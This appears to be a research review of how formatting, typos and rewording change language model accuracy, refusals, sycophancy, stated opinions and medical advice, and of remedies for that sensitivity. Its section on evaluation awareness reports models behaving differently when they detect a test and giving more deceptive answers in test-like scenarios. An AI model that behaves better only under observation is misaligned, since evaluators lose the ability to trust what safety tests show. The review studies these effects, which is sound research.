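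Synonyms reduced accuracy much less in Romanou and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and about 98% of human annotators' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.1 points and Qwen3-32B lost 0.5, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.7. GPT-5 again did worse, losing 4.8 points. For most models, then, the 7.7-point figure probably includes the effect of some changes in meaning as well as sensitivity to form.

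A small loss in accuracy doesn't always mean a model is robust. Replacing words with synonyms cost the smallest Llama model in Kostić and colleagues' study only 0.9 points, but it scored just 25.7% on the original questions, about the same as guessing.

### Does unfamiliarity predict the loss?

If unusual text lowers accuracy because it is unusual, accuracy should be lowest on the least familiar versions of a question. Gonen and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Lower perplexity, which indicates text more familiar to the model, went with higher accuracy on news topics but not on film reviews.

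The typo experiments fit the idea best, since accuracy fell as the number of typos rose. But more typos also make the words harder to identify, so the cause could be lost information. Comparisons between different kinds of change fit the idea less well. Adding a persona to the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 14.8 points, more than misspelling about half the words did, although a persona is usually fluent, common text. Five quotation marks at each end lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, and five line breaks by only 3.3. One possible reason is that quotation marks suggest the text is a quotation or part of a program, whereas line breaks suggest very little.

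Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in accuracy among formats that were all ordinary, which is hard to explain by unfamiliarity alone. They also took sequences of three formats, each a small change from the last, and checked whether accuracy kept rising or kept falling along the sequence. It did in about a third of cases, which is about what random ordering of the three scores would produce. A measure of familiarity that changes only gradually between similar formats could not predict these changes in accuracy.

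Formats that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. Most developers train on broadly similar web text, so a format common on the web should help most models. Differences in post-training data might explain why the best format varies between models. If so, a perplexity score from one model would be a poor guide to the best format for another.

How strongly a format affects the model's internal state may be a better predictor of the format spread. Sclar and colleagues recorded the last hidden state of Llama-2-7B just before it began to answer, and trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks when it used the 100 main directions of variation, so the hidden state still carries a clear trace of the format. The model's accuracy tends to vary more across formats on tasks where that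 trace is more prominent. The classifier's accuracy with only the two main directions had a correlation of 0.42 with the format spread for prompts with one worked example, and 0.56 for prompts with five.

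## How formatting changes refusals, stated values and honesty

Accuracy tests have an answer key, so researchers can count how often a typo or a stray tag makes a model wrong. There is no such key for much of what developers teach a chat assistant, such as declining some requests, telling the truth when a lie would be convenient, and not flattering the user. If these habits depend on how a request looks, a safety test written in one format may poorly predict behaviour in another.

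### Habits learned from a narrow range of text

Most of these behaviours come from post-training, which covers far less varied text than pretraining. A model sees the boiling point of water in encyclopaedias, school worksheets, recipes and code, but it probably learns to decline dangerous requests from tidy conversations in a single chat template. Those examples fit the rule "decline dangerous requests" no better than they fit "decline dangerous requests that look like ordinary chat messages". Unusual formatting can weaken refusals, as one would expect if the model has partly learned the narrower rule.

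Post-training data is seldom public, so the nearest evidence for this explanation comes from extra training that researchers ran themselves. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on harmless school maths problems. They sent it 400 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst grade. All three templates in the table use Llama's chat markers. One adds the standard wording of the Alpaca dataset, and another adds a safety prompt, a paragraph telling the model to be helpful and safe.

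| Template during maths training | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maths training | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Plain chat | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

In every column, the least safe model is the one trained with the template used in the test. One explanation is that the maths problems taught the model to answer whatever it was asked, most strongly in the format used for training. Changing the format made the model safer and kept most of the benefit of the training. The model trained with plain chat solved 33.4% of maths problems in that template and 30.0% with the safety prompt, compared with 20.3% for the original model in plain chat. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it when the model goes into use.

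The safety prompt includes an instruction to behave safely, so its column reflects a change in content as well as form. The Alpaca column is a cleaner comparison, and its harmful share was more than twice as high when the templates matched as when they didn't. Llama 2 is an old model, but the result suggests that unfamiliar formatting can weaken any behaviour that training has tied to a format, including harmful behaviour.

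### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy under rewording

In mid-2026, participants in a training programme for AI safety researchers spent five days testing whether rewording changes the results of alignment evaluations. They used 14 models of widely varying ability. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each prompt in 26 ways, ranging from typos and formatting changes to changes of tone and emotional slant. The three evaluations measured honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Other language models scored the replies.

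The participants found no clear sign that more capable models were steadier or that changes of tone mattered more than typos, though they had expected both. A rewording that made one model look worse often made another look better, or had no effect in a different evaluation. The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

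Results like these are hard to interpret without repeat runs, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers a question honestly half the time, regardless of spelling. If a researcher runs the clean and misspelled versions four times each, there is a 29% chance that the two honesty rates will differ by at least 50 percentage points. Testing more rewordings makes it more likely that at least one will seem to have a large effect.

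The participants ran each original prompt 20 times and each reworded version four times. They then compared how much the scores changed after rewording with how much they varied between repeats of the original. In the sycophancy evaluation, rewording made the larger difference for almost every model. Most models showed the same pattern for honesty and persuasion, but less clearly. Many scores were already close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction.

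To make room for repeat runs, the participants used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy. Repeat runs can show that a model responds differently when a scenario is reworded, but not that it would do so in other scenarios. The sycophancy result is therefore decent evidence that wording matters, but weak evidence of how much it matters in general. The comparisons also didn't include base models, so they can't show whether the assistants were losing habits from post-training.

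### Typos and tone in patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, a larger study of medical advice, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) also used repeat runs as the control. They altered the text of 61 cases of cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, then gave these to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialised medical model. They recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have something like a lab test.

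For each question, the effect of a change is

(1/n) Σ_i 1[T_i ≠ T′_i] − (1/n) Σ_i 1[T_i ≠ R_i]

where T_i is the advice for original message i, T′_i is the advice for the altered message, and R_i is the advice from another run on the original. The symbol 1[·] equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. If altered messages change the advice in 17% of cases and repeat runs change it in 10%, the effect is 7 points.

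The table gives the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the level for repeat runs.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed to it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
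| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column covers cases where clinicians thought the patient needed more care. Typos changed the advice slightly more often than extra spaces, but they did not clearly push it towards staying at home, since the 1.0-point figure has a margin of error of 2.6 points. Lower case pushed the advice towards staying at home more than any other change that affected only the form of the text.

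The two changes of tone are harder to interpret because a Llama model rewrote those messages, and because a dramatic or hesitant message may hint at how ill the patient is. Simple text rules made the other five changes, so those changes are much less likely to have altered the medical content.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but more patients were wrongly told to stay at home. Overall accuracy counts needless appointments and missed illnesses equally, although missed illnesses are more dangerous. Gourabathina and colleagues also found about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients when the messages contained extra spaces.

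They saw a different pattern when models diagnosed patients from 1,333 exam-style cases, some of them presented as simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points with every change. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy about as much as adding typos, even though the researchers had removed cases where gender was medically relevant. The losses might be similar because of how the researchers prepared or scored the altered cases, but the study does not identify a common cause.

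In the paper, the advice changed 7 to 9 percent of the time, counting changes in either direction, and advice to self-manage rose by about 5 points. The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported the 7 to 9 percent as an increase in suggestions to self-manage, which made the result sound more one-sided than it was. The researchers also say they do not claim that any particular change to the input will reliably raise or lower the level of care.

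Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work, then under review, the same kinds of change to messages did not affect human clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes a set of cases for comparing clinicians and models in this way. The models in the 2025 study are now well out of date, so its figures are better evidence that this type of failure occurs than of how large it is now.

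### Opinions that change with the question

Survey questions have no correct answers, so researchers can only check whether a model gives the same answer each time. In 2023 and early 2024, many researchers gave language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 papers that used the test, 10 of which used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option.

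Without the instruction to choose an option, three of four GPT models never picked one. Most replies without a valid choice included a statement that an AI has no personal opinions, and many included arguments for both sides. The instruction to choose had therefore produced much of the "opinion" recorded in the earlier papers.

The exact wording also mattered. Röttger and colleagues tried ten near-identical ways of introducing the statements, and set the models to always give their most probable answer to rule out chance. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model's did so on 14. Each model's overall position on the political map moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's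 2020 positions.

Both models still stayed in the economically left, libertarian quarter of the map. That fits a 2024 finding by Rozado, cited in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), that models lean in the same direction across different political tests. So a questionnaire may reveal a broad tendency even if answers to single questions are unreliable.

Factual answers change with formatting too, so unstable survey answers might just be another example of the same problem. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared the two directly. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three sets of factual questions and three sets of questions about opinions or values. For each question i, they calculated

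C_i = max_y n_i(y) / N_i

where N_i is the number of versions of the question and n_i(y) is the number of versions that received answer y. If a model answers "agree" to eight of ten versions, its consistency is 0.8.

| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Different option labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
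| Different spacing, case or layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Options in a different order | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Average of all changes | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Answers to opinion questions were less stable than answers to factual ones after every type of change. Spelling mistakes barely affected either kind of answer, while layout affected opinion answers much more than factual ones. The researchers suggest that a factual question has a fixed answer, which keeps the model's response stable. With an opinion question, the model may treat small details of the presentation as hints about how to respond. Source inference would predict the same gap, since likely sources agree on the boiling point of water but disagree about taxes.

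Part of the gap may come from how consistency is measured. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers the consistency score as much as moving to "disagree", and factual questions rarely have two answers that are so close. The row for option order needs more caution because the researchers explain how they matched new labels to the original options, but not whether they did the same after shuffling. If they compared letters, a model that kept choosing the same option would look inconsistent. They also name only model families, so readers can't tell how recent or large the models were.

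More recent commercial models are quite stable from one run to the next. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model completed them five times in English and five in Chinese. A classifier trained on some of the runs could identify which model had produced another run about 81 to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

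That stability applies to one set of instructions. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, some models changed their answers noticeably, especially on a questionnaire about moral values, while GPT-5.4 changed little. The two sets of runs took place in April and June 2026, so updates to the models could explain some of the difference. A model's answers can thus be very repeatable under each wording but differ between wordings. Repeat runs measure random variation, so researchers also have to vary the wording to find out how much it affects a stated value.

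### Recognising a test or recognising a format

Safety researchers worry about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. But benchmark questions tend to have lettered options and a rigid layout, while ordinary messages are usually less structured. A model that seems to recognise tests may only be responding to multiple-choice formatting.

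Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated recognising a test from recognising its format in Llama-3.1-8B. She trained one probe the usual way, on the model's internal activations, to distinguish benchmark questions from real user requests. She trained a second probe on four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer revealed the right label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as a test.

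| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Real user requests | 0% | 0% |
| Real user requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting structure rather than style.

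The other probe may simply have learned to recognise two collections of text, although its results look like evidence of real test awareness. All the conversational test items came from one dataset of dialogues, and another language model had written all the benchmark-style user requests. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the data are stand-ins and does not claim that evaluation awareness is absent.

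In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked the models themselves to identify tests. They scored how well each model ranked test prompts above ordinary ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. On chat transcripts, the best of 37 open models scored 0.714. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best score was 0.622, and the assistant version of Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508. Much of the apparent awareness in these models was therefore sensitivity to format.

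The researchers also tested prompts about whether a model is under its developer's oversight. Rewording these prompts sharply reduced some models' accuracy, but a probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98 on the reworded versions. This shows that the models' internal states carry a signal that doesn't depend on exact wording, though the signal could come from the subject matter. The mildest rewordings were neutral paraphrases, which change a prompt much less than turning a chat message into an exam question does.

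Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. Below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned layout or obviously artificial details. At around 12 billion, about 60% did, and the models more often mentioned a known benchmark or the purpose behind the question. The models' stated reasons may not match the computation behind their answers, and the study provides little evidence about commercial models, which are far larger.

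Whether a model behaves differently once it detects a test is a separate question. Nayan and colleagues added short statements to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. The average compliance rate was 18.0% with no addition, 13.2% with a statement that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% with a statement that the situation was real. If the models were more careful only under observation, telling them that the situation was real should not have lowered compliance too. Both statements may work as warnings.

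As a control for noise, they also ran identical harmless prompts and found almost no difference in compliance. But models nearly always comply with harmless requests, so this control is a poor measure of random variation on requests that a model might either comply with or refuse.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger change in behaviour. The researchers had a language model rewrite 371 role-playing scenarios that looked like tests so that they resembled ordinary use. Across six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The researchers concluded that models are more prone to deception when they perceive a test.

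The one rewrite the researchers print in full suggests another explanation. In the original, the model plays an employee who wants to spread false rumours about a co-worker, and a colleague asks about her. In the rewrite, a user competing with the co-worker asks for advice on how to make her look bad. A deceptive answer to the original stays in character, but answering the rewrite would mean helping someone harm a colleague. The researchers checked that every rewrite kept the original intent, but in this example the model's role changed along with the style. A test of form alone would keep the model in the employee's role and change only the layout.

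## What makes models less sensitive to form

Developers can try to reduce the effect of form before the text reaches the model, while the model answers, during training, or inside the network. Each remedy works only on certain kinds of damage, so whether it helps is also evidence about the cause.

### Cleaning the text first

A cleaning program can follow fixed rules, such as deleting invisible characters and collapsing repeated spaces. These rules take almost no compute and can undo some changes exactly. For example, deleting a zero-width space from the middle of "young" restores the original word before it reaches the tokenizer.

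But rules that look safe can destroy meaning. Stripping invisible characters misspells some Persian words, stripping leading spaces loses the grouping of lines in Python, and lower-casing turns "US" into "us". Stripping broken tags is harmless for the boiling-point question, but it removes what the model needs to answer "Why won't this table display?"

A language model can repair typos that fixed rules would miss, but this requires an extra run. It can also change the question, as the rewriting model in Kostić and colleagues' study did when it replaced technical terms. If the rewriter corrects a typo wrongly, the answering model receives a fluent question with no sign that the user meant something else.

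The evidence for rewriting is indirect. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's paraphrases did little harm and sometimes raised open models' accuracy. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing may standardise the language, or that models may do better on text written by models. Either effect would help a cleaning step, but GPT-4o paraphrased clean questions, so the result doesn't show how well it repairs damaged ones.

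Developers can also repair their own instructions, which stay the same while users' messages vary. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes a method that replaces words in an instruction step by step, based on how much each word affects results on a set of practice tasks. Developers have to repeat this process for every new task.

### Correcting a batch of answers

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They varied capital letters, separators, spacing and numbering styles, then measured the format spread over ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

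The most successful method without training was batch calibration. If a format pushes a model towards one answer, the push should be visible across a whole batch of questions. For each possible answer y, the method therefore subtracts the average log-probability over the B questions in the batch:

corrected score = log p(y | x) − (1/B) Σ_i log p(y | x_i)

Suppose a batch contains four yes-or-no questions, and the log-probability of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 3, 2, 1 and 0.4. Without correction, the model answers "yes" to all four. Subtracting the average difference, 1.6, leaves 1.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.2, so the last two answers become "no". This fixes two errors if the format had favoured "yes" and the last two answers should have been "no", but creates two if all four should have been "yes". The method can't distinguish a biased format from a batch in which most answers should be "yes".

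Batch calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and took almost no extra computing time. To test the method's weakness, Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the questions in each task. The ranks below compare five methods, where 1 is best, on a measure that gives no credit for always choosing the most common answer.

| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Average rank, original tasks | Average rank, unbalanced tasks |
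|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Baseline | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Averaging over five formats | 4 of 8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On unbalanced tasks, batch calibration did worse than the ordinary prompt. It also works only with a fixed list of answers whose probabilities the developer can read.

The fifth method, sensitivity-aware decoding, ranked last in both settings. It replaces a random 15% of the prompt's tokens several times and penalises answers whose probability varies a lot. Random replacements can change the question itself, so the method may penalise a correct answer whose probability should have changed.

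### Averaging, voting and restricting the answer

Averaging probabilities over five formats takes five runs, and it lowered accuracy because one bad format can pull the average down too far. Suppose four formats give the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 60%, and the fifth gives it 1%. The average is 48%, so averaging picks the wrong answer, whereas a majority vote would pick the right one by four to one.

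Voting doesn't require access to probabilities, so it also works with commercial models. Seleznyov and colleagues tried it on ten of the tasks. It reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, while accuracy hardly changed. Without voting, two small open models had spreads of 16 and 19 points on the same tasks, so the larger models had much less to gain, though the larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting can't help when most formats lead to the same wrong answer.

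A less demanding step is to pick the most probable of the allowed answers instead of letting the model write freely. This reduced variation across formats in all eight small models. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation fell from about 16 points to 1.5.

This seems to contradict Hua and colleagues, whose models looked steadier when a judge read their written answers. The scoring probably explains the difference. Seleznyov and colleagues required a written answer to match the correct one exactly, so they marked a right answer in an unexpected form as wrong, where a judge would have accepted it.

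### Longer reasoning

Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning protects Claude Opus 4.5 from typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Reasoning reduced the average accuracy loss by about 15%, from 2.79 points to 2.38. It improved accuracy more than robustness, and it corrected about 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong. It helped little on two of the six benchmarks, MathQA and TruthfulQA.

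GPT-5 also rated the model's reasoning as worse on the altered questions, and higher-rated reasoning went with higher accuracy. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only if it remains intact. That is plausible, but hard questions could cause both poor reasoning and wrong answers. The test also covers only one model from 2025, and newer models that reason at greater length might recover more.

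### Training on many formats

Training models on many formats has had mixed results. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models this way using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy rose well above that of the other methods, largely because this was the only one trained on correct answers to the same tasks. The format spread shrank significantly in one model, grew in another and showed no clear change in six. When the training examples came from a different collection, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt.

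They also tried adding a consistency objective, which penalises a model for making different predictions for two versions of the same question. The loss is

L = CE(ŷ₁, y) + CE(ŷ₂, y) + β × JS(ȳ₁, ȳ₂)

The two CE terms measure how little probability the model gives the correct answer y under each version. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two predictions are after averaging over the tokens of the response, and β weights that difference. In all the models tested, training with this loss gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than training on varied formats alone.

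In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested larger changes to wording and structure, but not typos or spacing. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from new kinds of task. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer.

Training on varied templates helped the two smallest models most when each batch used only one template. Compared with training on a single template throughout, this raised the score on the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B. For Llama-3.1-8B, several multi-template methods lowered the worst score. Every method left a gap of 40 to 57% between the best and worst templates.

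The consistency objective again added little to training on varied templates, which had already reduced the differences two- to fivefold. For the two Llama models, it made predictions more alike on held-out examples from the training tasks, but not on new tasks. A contrastive objective draws together the internal states for equivalent prompts and separates those for different ones. It worked when the prompts came with their answers, but had almost no effect at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik only partly tuned these objectives, so other settings might do better.

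Different templates can also push a model's weights in different directions during training. A gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The gradients from different templates broadly agreed, with an average similarity of 0.54 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. For 57 to 64% of the weights, at least two templates gave gradients with opposite signs, compared with 94% expected for five gradients with random signs.

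*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh, proposes two ways to resolve these conflicts. One discards the smallest changes, finds the majority direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three templates produce changes of +3, +2 and −1, and none is small enough to discard, the ordinary average is +1.3, while this method gives +2.5. The two methods nearly halved the variation in results on individual examples with little loss of overall accuracy, but only when training updated all the model's weights. They also require a separate gradient for each template.

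### Subtracting a shift inside the model

Random changes to a prompt can push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. For example, a ReLU replaces negative inputs with 0 and leaves other inputs unchanged, so a clean input of 0 gives an output of 0. If noise makes the input +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average input is still 0, but the outputs are 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues define the perturbation-induced bias of an internal feature or answer score M(x) as E[M(x + δ)] − M(x), the average effect of a random change δ. The simplest remedy is to subtract a constant b from M(x).

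Suppose a model answers yes when a score is above 0. The table shows two imaginary tasks, each with two questions.

| Task | Right answer | Clean score | Average score with typos | After subtracting 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| First | Yes | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Second | No | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Second | Yes | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

In the first task, typos raise both scores by 1.5, which changes the first answer from no to yes. Subtracting 1.5 from both scores restores the first answer and leaves the other correct. In the second task, typos move the scores in opposite directions. Subtracting a constant b can't fix both answers, because restoring the "no" requires b to be at least 0.5 and restoring the "yes" requires b to be below −0.5.

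Random scatter also limits the method. For a single question, Zhou and colleagues prove that a score changes by less than C + √(V/φ) with probability at least 1 − φ, where C is the size of the average shift and V is the variance of the change. With C = 1.5, V = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, removing the shift lowers this bound from 1.8 to 0.3. If V is 1 instead, it lowers the bound only from 4.7 to 3.2.

They tested three base models, looking for constants that improved both accuracy on altered prompts and the limits on how far scores could move. They found a suitable constant for only 7 of 23 combinations of model, task and type of change. Accuracy on altered prompts rose in six of those seven, by up to 12.8 points.

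A correction that depends on the input did better. The researchers fitted a linear formula that uses the model's internal state to predict the shift. They fitted it on clean prompts and altered copies, without correct answers. In the table, "format" means changes to separators and numbering, and "text" means a mix of invisible characters, markup wrappers and typos. All figures are averages across tasks.

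| Model | Type of change | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss recovered | Change in accuracy on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

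One task distorts the 20.1% figure for Llama. Format changes did little damage on that task, and the correction added more. Without that task, the average recovery is 58%.

The correction takes little compute, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how many prompts are altered. For Qwen with format changes, it gained 16.1 points on altered prompts and lost 2.7 on clean ones, so it improves the average result once about 14% of prompts are altered. For Llama with text changes, it gained 11.1 points and lost 13.4, so more than half the prompts would have to be altered. Adding a penalty when fitting the correction can reduce the loss on clean prompts. On one Qwen task, this removed a 3.8-point loss without reducing the gain on altered prompts.

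These results don't show how common the problem is, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks where the format changes had already lowered accuracy. Format changes had raised accuracy on eight Llama tasks, and on five of these the correction lowered accuracy on the altered prompts. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so users of most commercial models can't apply it.

### What the remedies suggest about the cause

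The success of batch calibration, which subtracts a number from the model's scores, suggests that formats often push answers in a consistent direction without destroying the information needed to choose between them. If typos had erased every difference between a question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", both would have the same score, and subtracting the same number from each could not separate them.

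Zhou and colleagues' preliminary tests on written answers support this for damaged text. In Qwen, they corrected the last token's state along the single direction in which altered prompts shifted it most consistently. At layer 8, this recovered 69% of the loss on maths word problems and 83% on short factual questions. A similar correction at layer 32 made both results worse, so the shift seems easiest to undo before the model has done most of its processing.

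A partial drift towards a default could produce a consistent shift. In the earlier customer-message example, a weak signal still made "complaints" more likely, but the network's built-in bias towards "billing" outweighed it. Subtracting that bias would restore the right answer. The same shift could also occur if the format suggested a source in which one answer is especially common. These remedies can't distinguish between the two explanations, but their success is evidence against a complete fallback to a default, which would leave no signal to recover.

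A consistent shift doesn't explain everything, since a suitable constant was hard to find. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from how the wording combined with the example, and on two tasks the share was above 70%. A wording that helps with one question can therefore hurt with another, which limits what any single correction or chosen format can achieve.

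The other remedies are weaker evidence about the cause. Voting works whenever most formats lead to the right answer, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from a consistent shift or from random scatter. Reasoning may help only a little because the model misreads the question at the start and then reasons from the wrong version, but Romanou and colleagues did not test this. Consistency training fails on new tasks, which suggests that models learn to ignore form only on the tasks they are trained on.
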